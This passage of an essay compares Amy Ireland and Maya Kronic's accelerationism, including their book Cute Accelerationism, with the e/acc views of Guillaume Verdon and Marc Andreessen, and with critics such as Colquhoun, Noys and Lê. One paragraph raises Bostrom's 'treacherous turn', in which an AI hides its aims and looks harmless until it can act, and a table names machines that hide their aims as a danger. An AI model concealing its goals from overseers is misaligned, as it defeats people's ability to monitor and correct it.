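Verdon and bayeslord mention Land in a footnote as having viewed capitalism as a form of intelligence, and Verdon still called himself "Landian" in that sense in 2026. Andreessen credits Land with the "techno-capital machine" and describes the same loop of cheaper goods and growing markets, but he reverses Land's conclusion. Land had described mankind as the machine's temporary host, whereas Andreessen writes that it "serves us" and is perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is".

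To support this, Andreessen cites William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value of their inventions, with the rest going to everyone else, and argues that falling prices act like a pay rise. These points describe much of the past two centuries fairly well. He goes further and says that comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Comparative advantage is the economist David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others.

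The principle suggests that people will have something to sell, but it doesn't determine the price. If a machine costs $2 an hour and does ten hours of a clerk's work in that time, no employer has a reason to pay the clerk more than 20 cents an hour for the same work. Cheaper goods would partly make up for the low wage, but the clerk might still depend mainly on what the machines' owners or the state chose to share.

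Andreessen expects energy use to rise a thousandfold, goods to become as cheap as pencils and the population to reach 50 billion or more. Because he thinks AI will prevent so many deaths, he calls deaths that result from slowing it down "a form of murder". His argument makes growth a duty, but only by leaving out any deaths AI might cause.

### Conquerors and instruments

The main differences from Ireland are these:

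| | Ireland's 2017 essays | Verdon | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | A runaway process that uses people to make machines | An intelligence that finds and captures energy | A machine that makes goods cheap for people |
| Who acts | The process, through people who think they are in charge | Builders, who can speed up what nobody can stop | Humans, as masters of technology |
| The future | Machines that no longer need people | Improved humans, hybrids and purely artificial minds | Many more people, on Earth and beyond |
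| Danger from AI | Machines that hide their aims | One company or state with much stronger AI than the rest | Too little AI, too late |
| What to do | Side with the process, without a programme | Build, share AI widely and leave it unregulated for now | Build, and defeat the ideas that slow growth |

Parts of Andreessen's manifesto sound like Ireland's "Man", who believes that women and machines both belong to him. Under the heading "Becoming Technological Supermen", Andreessen declares that "we are not victims, we are conquerors" and that technology must force the unknown "to bow before man". The second line adapts one by the Italian Futurist F. T. Marinetti, another of his patron saints, whose 1909 manifesto asked the same of poetry and also glorified scorn for women. Andreessen repeats none of Marinetti's misogyny and says that technology is indifferent to gender, but he still presents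 man as master.

He also wants people to transform themselves "deliberately and systematically" into the kind who can advance technology. He means this as self-improvement, but on Ireland's account it would be an example of the user being used. People remake themselves to suit the machines and take this as proof that they are in control, much as Nathan in *Ex Machina* believes he is running the test.

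Rising living standards can't settle this disagreement. Andreessen takes them as evidence that the machine serves people, but Ireland can reply, with Butler, that the machines reward whoever improves them. The two accounts would predict different outcomes only once machines could build and finance their own successors. Andreessen expects people to keep benefiting then, while Ireland expects human emancipation to end.

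They also disagree about danger. Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* reports that accelerationists consider the existential risks of advanced AI very low or nonexistent. Verdon told Hsu that today's models have little interest in their own survival. He said they start up, read some notes as in the film *Memento*, do a bit of work and shut down. But the hero of *Memento* leaves himself notes that trick him into murder, so the comparison is less comforting than Verdon intends. A machine planning Bostrom's treacherous turn would also look as harmless as the models he describes. Verdon is more afraid of concentrated power. He worries that whoever owns a far superior AI could dominate everyone else, which could happen even if the AI had no aims of its own.

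Verdon has adopted the Ccru's word "hyperstition". He says people who dwell on AI catastrophe make it more likely, just as drivers steer toward what they look at. This is doubtful as a general rule, since engineers who design fire escapes think about fires all day without making them more likely. He is more convincing when he says people worried about AI helped start the present boom by describing human-level AI so vividly that company founders wanted to build it. For Ireland, hyperstition works through people who don't control it, whereas Verdon uses it to gain control and says he became a person of "higher agency" by talking about being one.

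E/acc promises abundance, makes demands of governments and urges people to build, none of which Ireland's 2017 essays do. Verdon wants the US Constitution to protect "synthetic speech" and a right to computing power like the right to bear arms. He advises an anxious student to find work that moves humanity up the Kardashev scale, for instance at a rocket company.

E/acc's leaders also stand to gain from what they recommend. Andreessen invests in technology companies, and Verdon admitted he was "biased" when he predicted that computers like Extropic's would drive the next boom. These interests are a reason to check their promises carefully, though they don't refute their arguments.

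### Where they overlap, and where e/acc divides

Verdon is much closer to Ireland than Andreessen is. Like her, he denies that anyone can halt the process, telling Hsu, "You don't actually have the power to stop progress". Yet in the same interview he feared that a world government might ban whole branches of knowledge and stifle progress. If that could happen, progress is not inevitable. His argument shows only that a country that slows down alone will probably fall behind. Andreessen leaves more to choice, and quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is "open, not predetermined".

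Ireland and Verdon appeal to opposite parts of thermodynamics, and neither part shows where history is going. When a freezer makes ice, Ireland is interested in the ice, where order increases and time seems to her to run strangely, while Verdon is interested in the electricity the freezer uses and the heat it gives off.

Ireland and e/acc overlap most on the inhuman. Verdon and bayeslord say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and compare putting humans at the centre of morality to putting the earth at the centre of the heavens. In 2026 Verdon said he wanted to know how to align human culture with the persistence of machines, as well as the reverse. Ireland's question "What does capitalism want with you?" is similar, but she offers it as a diagnosis, whereas Verdon is proposing a project.

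Verdon expects more continuity than Ireland does. He thinks the "light of consciousness" will pass to new hardware and that the same scale, in watts, will still measure progress. Ireland holds that the result will differ in kind and can't be measured this way. Verdon compares the arrival of superintelligence to the edge of a black hole, which looks like a break from outside but feels smooth to someone falling through. He is right about the physics, but crossing that edge is also irreversible.

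Other people who use the e/acc label have more human aims. Verdon calls Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, "a famous e/acc". The New Atlantis describes Tan organizing recall campaigns in San Francisco and supporting a group that works on homelessness and public safety. That work doesn't require a successor to humanity, and Andreessen's hope for 50 billion people implies that humanity should grow rather than be replaced. The two groups can cooperate as long as faster AI also makes people better off, but if it stopped doing so, they would have to choose between faster AI and human welfare.

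Verdon hopes AI will lengthen human lives, and he and bayeslord have said that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare. But he also says he is "at peace" with every path, including machines "completely unanchored from humans". He would upload his mind if he could, but he doesn't need it to last for ever and is content to leave "bits of information" behind.

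## From 2024: Cute Accelerationism and the lines commentators draw

Ireland's accelerationism was changing while e/acc took shape. In 2020 the online publication Minority Report asked her and Maya B. Kronic, a philosopher and former Ccru member who works at Urbanomic, for a short text on cuteness. Ireland wrote back that it had "grown into a total beast", according to readthis.wtf's *Cute Circuitries Interview (with Amy Ireland)*. The text became their 232-page book, *Cute Accelerationism* (2024). Her other work has stayed closer to the occult. Unsound's *Amy Ireland*, a festival biography, mentions her editing and translating for Urbanomic and her foreword to *Revolutionary Demonology*, by the Italian collective Gruppo di Nun.

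### Cuteness as a feedback loop

Ireland and Kronic think of cuteness as a process with cute things as its by-products, whereas most people think of it as a quality of things like kittens and toys. Suppose an artist draws a character with enormous eyes. Fans make themselves up to look like her and post photographs through a filter that enlarges their eyes further. Other people copy the photographs, and the next artist draws for an audience used to bigger eyes. Ireland described cuteness to Dazed as "a feedback loop between the fictional and the real". Dazed's examples include boots modelled on the manga hero Astro Boy and a collection of pixelated clothes by the fashion house Loewe. The loop has the same structure as Land's circuit between commerce and industry, with faces and clothes in place of machinery.

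According to Mattie Colquhoun's blog Xenogothic, "Cute Accelerationism" also draws on the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's work on supernormal stimuli, which are exaggerated versions of the signals that trigger an instinct. An oystercatcher, for instance, will try to sit on an artificial egg far too big for it instead of its own. Cute characters similarly exaggerate the features of babies. Ireland and Kronic argue that such a face arouses the impulse to nurture and "decouples" it from reproduction, since the care goes to a toy or an avatar. Ireland had made a similar break in "Black Circuit", where robots that copy and alter themselves replace the human family.

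Her interest in deception carries over too. "Cute" is a shortened form of "acute" and once meant shrewd. Ireland and Kronic suggest the loss of this meaning may be "only a mask for some seriously cute moves". Ava in *Ex Machina* used the same disguise, but Ireland now writes as someone glad to have fallen for it.

### Against the hard men of the future

Kronic explained the book's change of tone to Iadarola in *Is Accelerationism the Same Thing As Falling in Love?*, an interview that the art magazine Spike published in January 2025. Kronic described the classic accelerationist future as "macho, martial", one in which people had to become grim and cold to side with robots like those of the *Terminator* films. As a contrast, Kronic recalled that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, answered "Kittens" when he was once asked what he could never have predicted about the internet.

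Ireland traced the hard style to a quarrel that began around 2017 among the bloggers of unconditional, right and gender accelerationism. Each tried to be darker than the others and to show that he alone could face reality. Her objection goes beyond taste. Xenogothic quotes this question from the book: "Was all that dark posturing just another way of stopping things from happening?" Someone who is trying to look hard still has a self-image to protect. If accelerationists want the process to change them, toughness is one more defence against it, and Garton's advice to let go applies to the people who repeated it most fiercely.

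"The future isn't sending robots to hunt us down and kill us", Ireland told Iadarola, because it is already inside us. She thinks people are now losing their old human shape through what she calls dollification. Her examples include cosmetic surgery to look like a doll, nail art, cat ears, miniskirts on boys and experiments with hormones outside medical supervision. These are real changes in how some people treat their bodies, but they don't rule out a future with killer robots, because a country where people make these changes can also build military robots.

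### Surrender, and what it assumes

Kronic summarizes accelerationism as the view that people should "submit to the future early enough" to help make it "too late to turn back". Kronic and Ireland compare this to falling in love, and they mean it literally, because the book grew out of their own relationship. Ireland said that nobody chooses to fall in love, but people choose whether to commit or to hold back and perhaps be miserable. They lost most of their security by committing. For a time Kronic lived in a field and Ireland in a tent behind her brother's shared house, and then the pandemic stranded them on opposite sides of the world. Kronic also wanted a way to think about gender transition that began from euphoria and did not depend on a fixed identity.

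The 2017 essays gave people little reason to side with the process. *Cute Accelerationism* offers one by promising "currents of joyful abandon". Unlike Andreessen, it does not promise comfort or safety. It also does not forecast where the process leads. Urbanomic advertises the book with the line "We do not yet know what Cute can do", which adapts Spinoza's remark that nobody yet knows what a body can do.

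The comparison with love, however, conflicts with Ireland and Kronic's claim that there is "no freedom or exit from the process". If early submission helps to make the future irreversible, it is not irreversible yet, and enough people holding back might prevent that future. Verdon's claim that nobody can stop progress has the same problem. Ireland and Kronic joke that finding the point where personal responsibility gives way to demonic forces is "a problem for sniffer dogs". But someone who helps to close off other people's choices is partly responsible for the result, even if they felt possessed.

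### What Ireland has said about e/acc

Ireland appears never to have commented on e/acc directly. In the Spike interview, only Iadarola mentions it, in an introductory list of competing factions. Ireland's piece on cryptocurrency and patriarchy, which P-U-N-C-H lists as a Q&A, appeared in *SPIKE #70*, the winter 2021–22 issue, before e/acc had a name. The contrast between her theory and e/acc is therefore based on comparing the texts.

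Ireland told Iadarola that accelerationism "doesn't just offer" a theory of history ending in the singularity of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularized the idea. The word "just" leaves room for a singularity as part of her account. In that account, something is changing human culture alongside capitalism, and people can understand it only afterwards. This is the anastrophe of her earlier essays, with the emphasis moved from machines to culture. Verdon and bayeslord, by contrast, name a "technocapital singularity" as the goal and propose a scale for measuring progress toward it.

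She also said, "It's not about us humans imposing our will on history." In her view, people have to be open to forces that are assembling the future through them. This directly opposes Andreessen, who calls technologists conquerors, but only partly conflicts with Verdon. He agrees that people don't command the process, but he wants them to become more forceful, whereas Ireland wants them to become more receptive.

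Her dislike of the grim style is harder to use against e/acc. Xenogothic dates the authors' first "cuteposting" to late 2019, more than two years before Verdon's announcement, so the joke was first aimed at older accelerationists. E/acc is also seldom grim. Like cute/acc, it spreads through silly memes and tells people they can enjoy the future.

### Market optimism without the revolution

Among the critics who separate e/acc from earlier accelerationism, only Colquhoun compares it with Ireland's work. Colquhoun's first attack, *Effective Accelerationism* (Xenogothic, December 2023), doesn't discuss her. It calls e/acc "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism" for the age of AI. Colquhoun accepts Garry Tan's description of himself as a centrist who wants abundance, and finds this embarrassing for anyone who calls themselves an accelerationist.

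Colquhoun draws on Mark Fisher, who thought capitalism arouses desires that it cannot satisfy and then has to hold back. Fisher wanted to strengthen those desires until they led beyond capitalism, rather than speed up everything in it in the hope that it would collapse. For example, an advertisement may sell a phone by promising a life of freedom and friendship, but the buyer gets only the phone. Accelerationists of Fisher's kind would encourage the desire for that life. The theorist Simon O'Sullivan pointed out that they have trouble distinguishing their own idea of progress from ordinary capitalist development, and Colquhoun argues that e/acc doesn't even try to.

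This is fair to Andreessen and Tan, but it leaves out Verdon's readiness to see machines replace humanity, which few market optimists share. Fisher's test would exclude Ireland from accelerationism along with e/acc, because her 2017 essays have no plan for getting beyond capitalism. It would also exclude Land, who likes capitalism.

In a February 2024 review, Colquhoun addresses this difficulty by reading *Cute Accelerationism* as an answer to Fisher. In this reading, cuteness is among the desires that capitalism "may produce but cannot contain". Colquhoun is a sympathetic reviewer, an accelerationist who had heard Ireland lecture in 2017 and calls her a "sorceress of cybernetics". The review gives good evidence that the book is more playful and more interested in queer life than e/acc is, but much less evidence that capitalism cannot contain cuteness.

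### The other cute accelerationists

Xenogothic draws a second line, separating Ireland and Kronic from a group known as Milady or Remilia. Milady is a set of digital portraits of anime-style girls, sold as NFTs (tokens that record ownership on a blockchain). Elon Musk has endorsed it. Some people around it also call themselves cute accelerationists. In their online manifesto, they mock e/acc's metrics and write, "There is no thermodynamic equation that explains why Hello Kitty is cute."

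Colquhoun replies that there is one "in fact". Hello Kitty consists of a few lines that anybody can recognize, which Colquhoun takes to show how much cuteness can condense. That would explain why people recognize her, but not why they love her, since a stop sign is just as simple and people feel no affection for it. The manifesto is right on this narrow point, and its joke exposes a real gap in e/acc, whose formula for energy doesn't cover what people love.

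Colquhoun's better argument is that Milady uses childishness as an excuse to stop thinking, declaring the time of theories over in a manifesto that is plainly theoretical. Ireland and Kronic use play as a way of thinking, and want to loosen the division between child and adult that Milady leaves in place. After the review came out, Colquhoun was told that the manifesto didn't represent the group and that the proper source was the blog of its central figure, Charlotte Fang. Colquhoun had already read the blog and dismissed it as a pastiche of Land with avatars for sale. The distinction is convincing as a judgement of two texts, but it can't show that everyone who bought a Milady thinks alike.

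### Noys and Lê: e/acc measured against Land

Benjamin Noys, who gave accelerationism its name, places e/acc on the right. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025), he describes it as accelerationism's return "in the upper levels of the corporate world". He says it borrows from Land and science fiction, and turns William Gibson's nightmare of corporations as living beings into a promise. His evidence is mainly that e/acc's aims now coincide with the market's. Vincent Lê adds, in a June 2026 essay for Aeon, that people aligned with e/acc backed Donald Trump in 2024 with donations and memes. Tan calls himself a moderate Democrat, so "right-wing" describes e/acc's economics better than its whole membership.

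Noys also criticises the whole movement, left and right. He compares it to Italian Futurism and says that it "turns technology from a social reality into a mythic force". He means that a data centre has owners, and workers who might run it differently. When a writer describes it as destiny, readers lose sight of who controls it, and merging with technology looks like the only thing left to do. Noys discusses Land, not Ireland, but his criticism applies to her as well. She and Kronic describe a demon riding them and history tumbling towards a "great asymptotic kitten". They acknowledge that they are making myths, whereas Andreessen does not when he claims that the machine works for us. Even so, a person whose face changes to suit a filter has been influenced by the company that designed it, and attributing the change to a demon obscures that company's role.

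Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land November*, a late 2025 column also about Land, makes the point about AI, accusing firms of "using the fantasy of technological inevitability as cover for a class war". The columnist agrees with Land that capital is largely beyond any individual's control, but denies that the outcome is settled, and blames failures of policy and regulation. On this account, chip makers and AI companies invest in one another and so give themselves reasons to keep the boom going. If so, people who surrender to the future early are going along with those companies' business plans.

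Lê draws the sharpest line, saying that the two kinds of accelerationism that now dominate the public mind both misunderstand a theory that began as "one man's ecstatic philosophy of human extinction". One is the accelerationism of white-supremacist terrorists, and the other is that of technology executives who expect something close to paradise. Land wanted to stop treating humans as central, but Andreessen makes them central again when he calls the techno-capital machine pro-human.

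Lê is right about Andreessen, but the contrast is too simple, because Verdon says he has no particular loyalty to biological life. Part of e/acc therefore keeps Land's indifference to the human, though in a happier tone. Calling the philosophy "one man's" also gives Land sole credit for ideas he developed partly with Plant. Once she is included, the original theory is already about women and machines escaping together, and Ireland inherits it as directly as anyone. Cute/acc would be hard to place by Lê's test, because it gives up the human being as a fixed form, as Land does, yet is full of human pleasure.

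### How much of Land is left?

One blogger thinks that Ireland and Kronic hide their debt to Land and the Ccru. *Thoughts on Alexander Avila's Patreon-exclusive guide to accelerationismn*, on neonvagabond.xyz, responds to a video that presents cute/acc as a successor to left accelerationism. The blogger objects that left accelerationists want to steer, while cute/acc means surrendering to a future in order to bring it about, an idea that comes from Land and the Ccru. Yet the book, the blogger writes, "tries to scrub all Landian and CCRU influences from its pages". The blogger suspects that the video's maker left Land out because Land's later politics made him toxic on the left, but calls the book's silence only "strange".

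The claim about descent is sound, since Ireland still explains accelerationism through anastrophe, but the claim about concealment goes too far. Kronic co-edited Land's collected writings and spoke openly to Iadarola about the Warwick years. The phrase "a different meltdown" in the book's opening also looks like a reference to Land's essay "Meltdown". The blogger also wrongly describes both Ireland and Kronic as members of the Ccru, when only Kronic belonged to it.

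Other readers had already placed Ireland in a different intellectual lineage. In *A Feminist's Guide to Accelerationism*, aly (2020) listed "Black Circuit" alongside Irigaray and Plant in a reading list meant to annoy neo-reactionaries, and in 2025 called it "spiteful" but well-meant. Both lineages are accurate but incomplete. The blogger also worries that without the darkness, the theory could shrink to a cheerful mood and lose its sense that the future may be frightening as well as exciting. E/acc also offers a cheerful mood about technology.

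### Who sells the cat ears?

That worry raises the most serious doubt about how far cute/acc is from e/acc. Companies make money from cuteness, and they benefit when customers surrender to it joyfully. E/acc encourages builders and investors to go faster, and cute/acc may serve the same market by encouraging buyers to stop resisting. The critic Sianne Ngai had already included the cute in what The White Review's *Interview with Sianne Ngai* describes as her taxonomy of capitalism's aesthetic features. Tinbergen's oystercatcher also supports the doubt, since the bird gains nothing from the giant egg and sits on it because somebody made the egg to exploit its instinct.

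Kronic in effect replied when Iadarola asked about music. Following Deleuze and Guattari, they said that capitalism releases new and possibly liberating things but also locks them down in new forms. Critics who see only the locking down treat every new sensation as "more capitalist stuff" and miss what has changed. Kronic's example is PC Music, a label whose artists exaggerated the bright voices and bouncing sounds of commercial pop until they became strange. Xenogothic mentions "Hey QT" (2014), a song from the same circle. It is a jingle for an energy drink, but it still gave some listeners a new idea of what a voice or a body could be.

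The reply restores the half of Deleuze and Guattari that Land dropped, and it separates cute/acc from e/acc more than any difference of style does. Andreessen and Verdon fear capture by governments or a single dominant company, but they treat the market itself as a force for release. For Kronic, the market both captures and releases, so its growth can't count as liberation.

The reply gives no way to tell release from capture in a particular case, and surrender makes it harder to find out. Ireland's examples of dollification include both home experiments with hormones and cosmetic surgery. A person who takes hormones without a clinic's permission may be escaping a role that others chose for them, while another who pays a surgeon to match a filter may be buying the next product in a series. The reverse may also be true, depending on what each person wanted and what they are free to do afterwards.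 McKenzie Wark, in a comment on Ireland and Kronic's book, wrote that she wanted it and that it also "points to wanting something more". To notice when a purchase has failed to satisfy that wish, people need some of the distance from their desires that cute/acc encourages them to give up.
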